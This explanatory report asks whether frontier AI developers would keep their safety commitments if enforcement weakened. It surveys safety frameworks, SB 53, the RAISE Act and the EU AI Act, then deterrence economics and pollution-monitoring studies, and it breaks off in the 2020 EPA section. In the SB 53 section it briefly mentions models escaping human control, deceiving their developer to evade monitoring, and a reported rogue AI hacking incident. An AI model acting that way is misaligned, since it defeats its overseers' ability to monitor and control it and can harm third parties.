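# Would AI developers keep their safety commitments if enforcement became less likely?

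## What AI developers have promised and who can enforce it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Since 2023, most of them have published promises to test these models for severe dangers, guard them against theft, and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. These promises were voluntary at first. In 2026, California law began requiring the largest developers to follow the safety rules they publish, and since August of that year the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU's rules. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whether developers would keep their promises if punishment became less likely depends a good deal on which promises carry a punishment.

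### What a safety framework contains

AI developers make most of their safety promises in safety frameworks, which are published rules for assessing severe risks from their models and for what they will do when a model crosses a risk threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares three early frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies have since revised the wording, but the 2024 versions clearly show the parts of a framework.

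A framework starts with risk categories, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves without human control, and the automation of AI research. Within a category, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model gained them. One of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity thresholds was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak defenses.

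Developers run evaluations during training, before release and afterwards to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, when OpenAI evaluated its o1-preview model in 2024, its staff wrote questions about biological threats with the help of biologists, compared the model's long answers with those of experts, and tested how well it could automate laboratory work. They concluded that it could help experts plan the use of known biological threats, and graded it "medium" on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to release a model that scored medium or below after safeguards were in place, so o1-preview qualified. If a model still scored "high" after safeguards, the company could continue developing it but could not release it.

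The safeguards are meant to restrict how people can use the model and to protect it from theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model without the protections the developer built around it. Anthropic tied its safeguards to its thresholds. Once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic's policy required a stricter standard (ASL-3) against misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers.

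The promise to hold a model back is potentially the most expensive one. All three companies set conditions under which they would halt development or release because of inadequate safeguards.

The developer picks the threshold, writes the test, grades the result and decides whether the safeguards are enough. The 2024 frameworks' provisions on oversight by boards or outside parties were mostly intentions to explore it. An outsider who wants to show that a company broke its framework will usually have to rely on documents the company wrote.

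The commitments fall into three groups by legal force: purely voluntary promises, public statements that consumer-protection law can treat as deceptive, and commitments that a statute makes binding. A single sentence in a framework can belong to more than one group.

### Voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made commitments to the White House that included security testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These went further, with signatories promising to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine schemes for governing frontier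 AI that runs to June 2026, counts twenty signatories and ranks the Seoul text among the two lightest schemes.

According to CSIS, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, also has voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

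No authority can fine a company merely for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments. The same is true of a company's own policy where no statute covers it, and the company can change that policy at any time.

### Public statements and the law of deception

Publishing a promise creates some legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent. It has applied this rule to privacy policies since the late 1990s. Most firms did not have to write one, but a firm that published a policy and then handled data differently had misled its customers. The same reasoning would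 apply to a developer that advertised a safety test it never ran.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) authority over deceptive practices would cover some broken promises much more easily than others. A false statement about the present ("we tested this model for biological risk") is a straightforward target. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because a company that openly withdraws it before acting has arguably deceived nobody. A deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions, and someone paying for a chatbot to draft emails may not have chosen it for its biosecurity thresholds. For a first deception, the FTC typically obtains an order to stop, and heavy civil penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012 and was penalized $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. State attorneys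 general can bring similar cases under their own consumer-protection laws.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes part of a company's own framework legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

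The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

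A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The framework has to cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, weight security and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The law sets no minimum for any of them. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the company chooses its standards and methods and then has to follow them.

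Under California law, a company that materially changes its safety framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore stop keeping a promise either by breaking it and risking a penalty, or by rewriting it and explaining why. Some developers also publish a separate compliance framework to satisfy the law while keeping their older safety framework. The legal duty to comply then applies most clearly to the compliance framework, and a promise that appears only in the older document may still be voluntary.

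SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. This ban is easier to enforce than the federal rule on deception because it doesn't require that a consumer was misled, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

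Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers theft of weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could easily fall outside this definition. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported such a gap after an OpenAI hacking incident in 2026.

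Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from California's public-records law. The public will instead get an anonymized annual report, starting in 2027. Outside audits are not compulsory because legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

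Enforcement therefore depends heavily on employees. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

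Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned statement, or does not comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a safeguard missing for six months is one violation or many. SB 53 itself does not let the state block a release.

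An earlier draft capped penalties at $10 million, according to the same Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed higher penalties for expensive models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts SB 1047's maximum at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% after that. For a training run that used $100 million of computing, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

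### New York and the other states

New York similarly reduced the penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended version cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

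The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's size thresholds and its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, but it differs on enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office, which can charge them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. They also pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law, so ordinary state budget cuts should hurt the office less than they would most regulators. The attorney general brings the larger cases, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. CSIS notes that the act, unlike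 SB 53, has no whistleblower protections.

These bodies are new. In September 2026, Spangler reported the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) dates the attorney general's dedicated unit to 17 November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, and reports that recruitment was still under way. Illinois has joined the two states with its own law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), which CSIS describes as making third-party evaluation a firm obligation.

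### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives its enforcer, the European Commission, much stronger tools. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before or after release, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Refusing a request for information is itself an offense, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining a company that refuses.

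The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains how to do this and calls for a safety framework. But the duties come from the Act, so a company cannot weaken them by editing its framework, as it can in California.

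### Where enforcement could fall

Enforcement probability here means the chance that a breach ends in a sanction. It is the product of three chances: that someone detects the breach, that the authority then acts, and that the sanction stands. For a purely voluntary promise, the product is close to zero even if the breach is obvious, because no authority has the power to act. Deception law raises it slightly where the company has also said something false, but enforcement can hardly become less likely than it already is.

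The statutory commitments are the ones whose enforcement could become less likely. To detect violations, California relies on the companies' own reports and on a fairly small group of protected employees. Enforcement action there depends on one elected official, and in New York it depends on a unit that is still hiring. The federal government could also affect whether a sanction stands. CSIS describes an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House recommendations of March 2026 that asked Congress to override such laws. By its own terms, SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. There is also pressure in the other direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November 2026, announced next steps on mandatory safety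 standards and oversight.

A lower chance of enforcement could still affect the voluntary promises indirectly. Customers, investors, employees and journalists can punish a company for breaking its word only if they find out, and some of what they know now comes from documents that companies must by law publish and not falsify. If nobody enforced those duties, the documents might become less detailed or less reliable, making broken promises harder to detect. So the question is how far developers would relax the commitments now required by statute if enforcement became less likely, and whether informal sanctions would keep working for the voluntary ones without that legal support.

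## How detection and penalties enter a firm's decision

Economists usually approach this question with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In his model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives. The model is a crude description of a company, but it shows where a weaker regulator would affect its decision.

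### The compliance condition

Suppose a firm would gain an amount g by breaking a commitment. For an AI developer, g could be the money saved on a skipped evaluation, or the revenue from releasing a model three months early. If the breach ends in a sanction, the firm pays a legal penalty F. It also suffers a reputational penalty R, which is whatever it loses through customers, investors, partners and staff once they learn of the misconduct. Write p for the enforcement probability. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, complies when

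g ≤ p(F + R).

A firm that would gain 20 from a breach will comply if it has a 30% chance of losing 100, and will break the commitment if the chance is 10%.

The formula assumes that a firm incurs F and R together. In practice, a newspaper can expose a breach that no authority pursues, and the firm loses R without paying F. Where this happens often, the firm has more reason to comply than the formula implies, and a weaker regulator reduces that reason by less.

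Because p is the product of three chances, a fall in any one of them lowers it. Suppose someone detects half of all breaches, the authority acts on three quarters of those, and four in five sanctions survive a challenge. Then p is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.30. If the authority loses most of its lawyers and acts on only a quarter of the breaches it knows about, p drops to 0.10, even though the detection rate and the share of sanctions that survive a challenge haven't changed.

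Firms can also reduce their chance of being caught. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on pollution enforcement, describes how a factory can make itself harder to inspect, for instance by surrounding one illegal outlet with many legal ones. In Heyes's own model, more thorough inspections push firms toward transparent equipment, but more frequent inspections can push them toward equipment that is harder to inspect. An AI developer that writes its own evaluations and keeps its own records has similar opportunities to make its conduct hard to check.

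Firms can also contest a sanction. When William Reilly ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), he complained that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. A bigger fine gives firms more reason to contest it. In a model by Nowell and Shogren that Heyes describes, raising the fine for illegal dumping can increase dumping because firms spend more on contesting cases.

### Who changes behavior when p falls

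If F + R is again 100 and p falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the largest gain that enforcement can deter falls from 30 to 10. Firms that would gain less than 10 from a breach still comply, and firms that would gain more than 30 were already in breach. Only the firms in between change their behavior, so the loss of compliance depends on how many there are.

In an industry where five firms would gain 5 from a breach and five would gain 50, the fall in p changes nothing, because the same five firms comply before and after it. If all ten firms would instead gain 20, all ten switch from compliance to breach. In Heyes's general version, the compliance rate is the share of firms whose cost of complying is no greater than the expected penalty, so a small change in enforcement matters only if many firms have compliance costs close to that penalty.

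California's law covers only a handful of developers, too few to expect compliance to fall smoothly as enforcement weakens. These developers may also gain similar amounts from a given breach, since they sell similar products. The regulator could therefore lose much of its enforcement capacity with no visible effect on compliance, then lose a little more and see several developers stop complying.

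Firms can also comply with many commitments partially, and in those cases the size of the fine can matter less than how much it grows with the violation. Heyes points out that once a firm has decided to violate a rule, how far it goes depends only on how much each additional violation adds to the penalty. If a court counted a safeguard missing for six months as a single violation of California's law, a developer that had already gone one month without it would save money by going without it for five more, at no extra legal risk.

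### Certainty and severity

In theory, lawmakers can offset a tenfold fall in the chance of conviction by raising the penalty tenfold. Becker argued that this appeals to governments because catching offenders requires police, lawyers and courts, while a fine only transfers money. The cheapest policy would therefore combine a very low chance of conviction with a very large fine. He suggested that pressure to save money on policing helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly but caught so few offenders.

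This substitution has limits when the offender is a company. Legislators cap fines, as California's did, so an attorney general cannot offset a fall in p by seeking a fine above the cap. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and Heyes cites evidence that large US companies have moved environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so a higher F can lower p. Firms also have more reason to appeal a large fine, and the delay lowers its present value. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, a penalty of 100 due in four years is equivalent to about 68 today.

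Firms also have to estimate p, the chance that a breach is sanctioned, and where sanctions are rare they have little evidence to use. Suppose a firm watches an authority deal with 20 breaches and sees no sanction. It still can't rule out a p of 10%, because at that rate 20 breaches in a row would go unsanctioned about one time in eight.

Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that equal percentage changes in the probability and size of punishment have the same effect only on someone who is neutral about risk. A person who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment, and a person who enjoys it responds more to the probability. Judges have long believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker pointed out that, if they are right, offenders must on the whole like taking risks.

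The evidence from regulation does not settle whether the probability or the size of a penalty matters more. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found in laboratory experiments that raising the penalty deterred more violations than an equivalent rise in its probability. Friesen and Earnhart (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, found that regulated facilities responded about equally to both. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, examined wastewater from American chemical plants and found that probability had the larger effect where enforcement was already strong. Where enforcement was weak, raising either the probability or the size of a penalty was associated with more pollution.

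An earlier draft of the chemical-plant study, Earnhart and Friesen (2014), covers 508 large plants from 1995 to 2001 and offers an explanation. Some managers get satisfaction from obeying the law, and a threat of punishment can crowd out that satisfaction. A strong threat makes up for the loss, but a weak one may not. If so, removing a weak threat might reduce compliance only slightly, though the satisfaction may not return as soon as the threat is gone. The plants in the sample were also fairly law-abiding, with average discharges at about a third of the permitted level.

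### The Harrington paradox

Firms seem to comply more often than the compliance condition predicts. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington collected American enforcement records and pointed out that most firms' compliance was hard to explain by penalties. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty for a violator it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. Later writers named this the Harrington paradox. In Connecticut, according to figures that Heyes takes from Harrington, the authorities knew of about 800 violations in an average year. They imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221, which works out at less than $6 per known violation.

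Harrington's answer was escalating enforcement, in which the regulator inspects a firm more often and fines it more heavily after catching it once. The regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes in the strict group gets a chance to move back.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in a laboratory with specific numbers. In the lenient group, each firm has a 20% chance of being inspected each period, and the fine for a violation is 50. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300. A strict-group firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. In the version most relevant here, complying costs 200 per period.

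A firm in the lenient group faces an expected fine of 10, so it will not spend 200 to comply, even allowing for the risk of being moved to the strict group. It cheats until an inspector catches it. In the strict group the expected fine is 150, which is still less than 200, so a firm that considered only the current period would keep cheating. But complying there also gives the firm a 45% chance (50% × 90%) of returning to the lenient group, where it can cheat cheaply again. If future costs are discounted by 10% per period, a firm in the strict group that complies whenever it is there and cheats whenever it is in the lenient group has expected total costs of about 877, compared with 1,500 if it cheats forever. The firm therefore pays 200 to avoid an expected fine of 150 because doing so lowers its total costs, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

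Such a firm is in the strict group, and therefore complying, about 31% of the time. It would never comply if the regulator treated every firm as strictly as it treats the strict group. But this approach works only if a firm that passes an inspection has a good enough chance of returning to the lenient group. If that chance is only 10%, complying costs more than cheating and the firm never complies.

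Cutting inspections can also eliminate this leverage. If the regulator halves the inspection rates in both groups, the same firm expects costs of about 994 if it complies in the strict group and 750 if it always cheats, so it stops complying altogether. Cutting inspections only in the lenient group does less harm because the firm still complies whenever it is in the strict group, although it is there only about 18% of the time. A regulator short of staff would therefore do best to maintain its inspections of known offenders.

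People do not follow these calculations exactly. Cason and Gangadharan's 114 student participants, facing these incentives, complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% of the time in the lenient group, where the model predicts 100% and zero. Participants complied less when compliance cost more or release was less likely, but their behavior shifted gradually instead of switching at a threshold. A fall in p might also reduce compliance gradually where the model predicts a collapse. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs.

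### Escalation under the US Clean Air Act

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) provides the most detailed estimate of how escalation affects real firms. It uses enforcement records for 107,705 American plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013, with one observation per plant per quarter. Plants were in compliance in 95.6% of the 2.36 million observations, and regulators inspected about 10% of plants in a given quarter.

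The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections, deadlines for fixing their problems, and fines that average about 13 times those of ordinary violators. At one Texas oil refinery, a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other compounds in 2011, and the plant received the label. In 2012 it had another minor release, of a type that had occurred there before, and the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery lost the label in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

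In Blundell and colleagues' model, a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest in cutting pollution or accept further inspections and fines. The researchers inferred from plants' actual investments how much plants disliked investing and being inspected, compared with paying fines. For the most common type, about 44% of plants, an investment was as unwelcome as $450,000 in fines, and an inspection was as unwelcome as a $37,400 fine. Survey data suggest that such an investment costs about $1.1 million. If so, each dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40 in all, perhaps because of legal work and damage to its reputation.

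The researchers then simulated a regulator that fined violators at comparable plants equally and attached no extra cost to the high-priority label. With total fines unchanged, the share of plants in compliance fell from 95% to 67%. Average pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.53 million to $4.04 million per plant per quarter, though the damage estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.19 million. Without escalation, the regulator would have had to collect about six times as much in fines to keep damage at its original level. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced damage by only about 3%.

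We can't infer from these figures what would happen if inspections became rarer. Blundell and colleagues changed the fines and the cost of the label but held the inspection policy fixed, because their data could not show how violations would change under a different one. The model also treats violations as accidents that plants then decide whether to fix, so it leaves out any effect of enforcement on how carefully plants avoid them. This second omission matters for AI developers because skipping a promised test is a decision, not an accident. The result does suggest that a regulator with small fines can achieve much more by treating repeat offenders differently. New York's AI law does this to a limited extent by setting a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, while California's sets the same maximum for all violations.

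### Other explanations for high compliance

The paradox of high compliance under weak enforcement may be partly an illusion, because regulators generally count a firm as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study found that 65% of industrial sources violated their limits at some point, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, studied Norway, where inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found. They found that minor violations, which the authorities treated laxly, were common, while serious violations were rarer, but the authorities could credibly threaten to punish those harshly.

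If mismeasurement is the explanation, the simple compliance condition is correct. A fall in p would then greatly reduce compliance with the serious rules but have little effect on compliance with rules that nobody enforced anyway. Official statistics could mislead about both, because fewer inspections find fewer violations, and recorded compliance may even improve.

Regulators may also get compliance by bargaining. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing* (1999) argues that the EPA tolerated violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others. Suppose a firm must spend 15 to comply with each of two rules and faces an expected penalty of 10 for breaking either. Without a deal, it would break both and expect to pay 20. If the regulator agrees to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm pays only 15, so it accepts. It would still accept if the expected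 penalty fell slightly, but below 7.5 per rule, breaking both becomes cheaper and the firm stops complying with either.

Another possibility is that firms overestimate the risk. They may remember one famous prosecution and not know about the hundreds of cases an agency dropped. Compliance would then depend on what firms believe p to be, and those beliefs would lag behind changes in the actual p. A quiet cut in inspections might change nothing for years, whereas a public announcement that the authority had stopped bringing cases could change behavior quickly.

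Researchers outside economics have put more weight on norms. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe interview studies that trace compliance to social norms and to corporate cultures that encourage it. Friesen and Earnhart also found that corporate culture was an important influence on compliance. Heyes notes that equations estimated to explain how honestly firms report to regulators still predict some honest reporting when every enforcement variable is set to zero. If norms sustain compliance in this way, a fall in the likelihood of enforcement does little at first. But people may also be more willing to comply when those around them do, as the political scientist John Scholz has argued, in which case a few defections could spread. Firms could therefore keep complying after a small decline in enforcement but stop after a competitor's conspicuous breach.

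The people who make a firm's decisions also have careers to protect. Shareholders bear a corporate fine, while a manager who approved the breach may lose nothing or may lose their job. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that American authorities were increasingly penalizing individual employees and officers as well as companies. A manager who fears personal blame may comply even when the firm would profit from a breach. That fear depends mainly on whether the breach would be discovered, so it could persist if an authority stopped suing companies, but not if inspections, reports and whistleblowers no longer exposed breaches.

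## What firms do when monitoring lapses

The compliance condition predicts that firms will comply less when inspections stop, even if the rules and penalties stay the same. Official records are a poor test of this, since regulators choose where to inspect and fewer inspections find fewer violations. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers look for natural experiments, in which events outside the firms' control change enforcement. They also need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on inspectors, such as satellite readings of air pollution.

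### Coal plants during a government shutdown

The US federal government shut down from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019 after its funding lapsed. The EPA kept working for a week on leftover money, then sent home about 95% of its staff from 29 December to 27 January, including nearly all of its roughly 600 pollution inspectors. The limits on power plants' emissions did not change.

Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, used this furlough to study coal-fired power plants. Sensors in the plants' smokestacks continuously record emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and they kept doing so during the shutdown. Particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, has no such routine record. The EPA enforces limits on it through manual sampling and site visits, and both stopped. The chance of detecting a violation therefore fell for particulate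 matter but stayed about the same for the two gases.

In *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, an early draft of the study, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2020) measured particles by aerosol optical depth, which NASA derives from satellite images and which rises as particles block more sunlight. They averaged it over the area within three kilometers of each of 204 plants. Since the shutdown affected every plant in the country, they compared each plant with itself in the previous five winters. If optical depth around a plant usually rose by 0.01 between autumn and January, but rose by 0.03 in the shutdown winter, they would attribute the extra 0.02 to the furlough. They also adjusted for weather and for how much electricity the plant generated.

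During the furlough, aerosol optical depth around the plants was 0.018 to 0.022 higher than expected, depending on how many weeks of autumn the comparison included. This was 15% to 20% above the expected level. Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* gives the American average as 0.10 to 0.15. In the eight weeks after inspectors returned, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference from normal.

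The two gases serve as a control because most innocent explanations would have affected them too. If plants had burned more coal to meet demand in a cold January, for instance, they would have emitted more of all three pollutants. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in either gas, but their estimates are fairly imprecise. The draft's margins of error allow for a rise of anywhere from 2% to 29% in particles, up to about 11% in sulfur dioxide, and up to about 5% in nitrogen oxides. The contrast with particles is therefore clearer for nitrogen oxides than for sulfur dioxide.

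The most likely explanation is that operators turned down their electrostatic precipitators, which use static electricity to remove particles from smoke. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, a summary for general readers, write that precipitators cost money to run and that operators can quickly switch them off and on. The researchers had no records from the precipitators themselves, so they reached this conclusion by elimination. They found no sign in carbon dioxide emissions that plants had switched to dirtier coal, and no sign in the electricity produced per unit of heat that plants were running less efficient boilers.

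The savings were probably modest. The draft estimates that an average plant spends about $23,000 a day running its scrubbers, which mainly remove sulfur dioxide, and gives no equivalent figure for precipitators. But operators risked little during the furlough. They also risked little once inspectors returned, because a plant that switched its precipitator back on in late January left no routine record of its emissions over New Year.

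The plants may not have caused the whole increase, and they may not have broken the law. The satellite measures particles from every source in the area, and a plant can emit more while staying under its limit. Because of clouds and snow, there were usable satellite readings for fewer than one in five plant-days that winter. An unrelated national event could also explain the data if it raised particles but not gases and lasted exactly as long as the furlough, although Zhang and colleagues know of none. The main estimate is a 30-day average, so it can't show whether operators reacted on the first day or the tenth.

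The study also covers only a temporary lapse. On a podcast by Resources for the Future, a research institute, Khanna said that plants would have reason to emit more when monitoring is less stringent, but called this "a suspicion—not an analysis of data". Operators had a second opportunity to emit more during the even longer shutdown of autumn 2025. Planet Detroit (2025) quoted a union leader at the EPA who said that the agency had again furloughed most of its inspectors, along with the lawyers who bring its cases.

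### Air monitors that run one day in six

Plants could not have known long in advance when the 2018–19 furlough would begin or how long it would last, but other gaps in monitoring are announced publicly in advance. The EPA uses outdoor monitors to decide whether each county's air meets national limits on particulate matter. Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must fetch and analyze by hand. To save money, the agency lets many sites run only every sixth day, which in 1993 cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. At the end of each year, it publishes the monitoring dates for the next year.

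*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day, using data from 2001 to 2013. A six-day cycle doesn't match the working week or any weather pattern, so pollution should not follow it unless people are responding to the monitoring schedule. Zou found 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the monitored day.

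There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or at sites that follow the six-day calendar but measure toxic pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also tracked 490 places where a monitor shut down for good. The gap there had been about 2.1%, and it closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. That suggests people had been holding pollution down while the monitor ran, and had not polluted more on other days to compensate.

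This happened mostly where a county was at risk of failing. After a month in which fine particles exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the gap was more than 7%. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap. If ground-level pollution varied by the same 7%, a county whose air usually contained 15.8 micrograms would record about 14.8, which could be enough to pass.

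Local governments probably contributed to this gap. When a county fails to meet air quality standards, the EPA penalizes the whole area. Factories there face stricter permits and more inspections, and the state can lose federal highway money. A single factory gains little by cutting its emissions for a day, and it usually doesn't have last month's readings. Local air agencies have those readings and decide when to issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that agencies were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. But the monitoring schedule affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, too few to explain the whole gap.

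Some of the rest may come from factories that can easily shift production between days. Wood-product manufacturers typically run at about 60% of capacity, and counties with many of them were more likely to have large gaps. But Zou had no direct evidence that officials coordinated with factories, and the satellite data can't show who cut back. The study also can't show that anyone broke a rule, since it is legal for a county to have cleaner air on monitored days.

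Zou argues that coal plants would struggle to follow such a schedule because they often run around the clock and changing their output for a day would be expensive. This can be reconciled with the shutdown study, since a plant can turn down a precipitator without generating less electricity. The incentives also differed, because the furlough removed inspectors who could have penalized a particular plant, whereas a county monitor gives any one plant little reason to cut its emissions for a day.

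More frequent monitoring seems to remove most of the problem. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because anyone wanting to look clean would have had to cut back twice as often. However, Zou did find signs of a response at the sites in this group that were far from any daily monitor.

### The EPA's enforcement policy of March 2020

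On 26 March 2020 the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. The head of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas industry group, had asked for such relief six days earlier, according to the news site Grist. The policy, which ended on 31 August, left pollution limits in place, but firms now knew they could probably skip some of the tests that would show whether they were meeting those limits.

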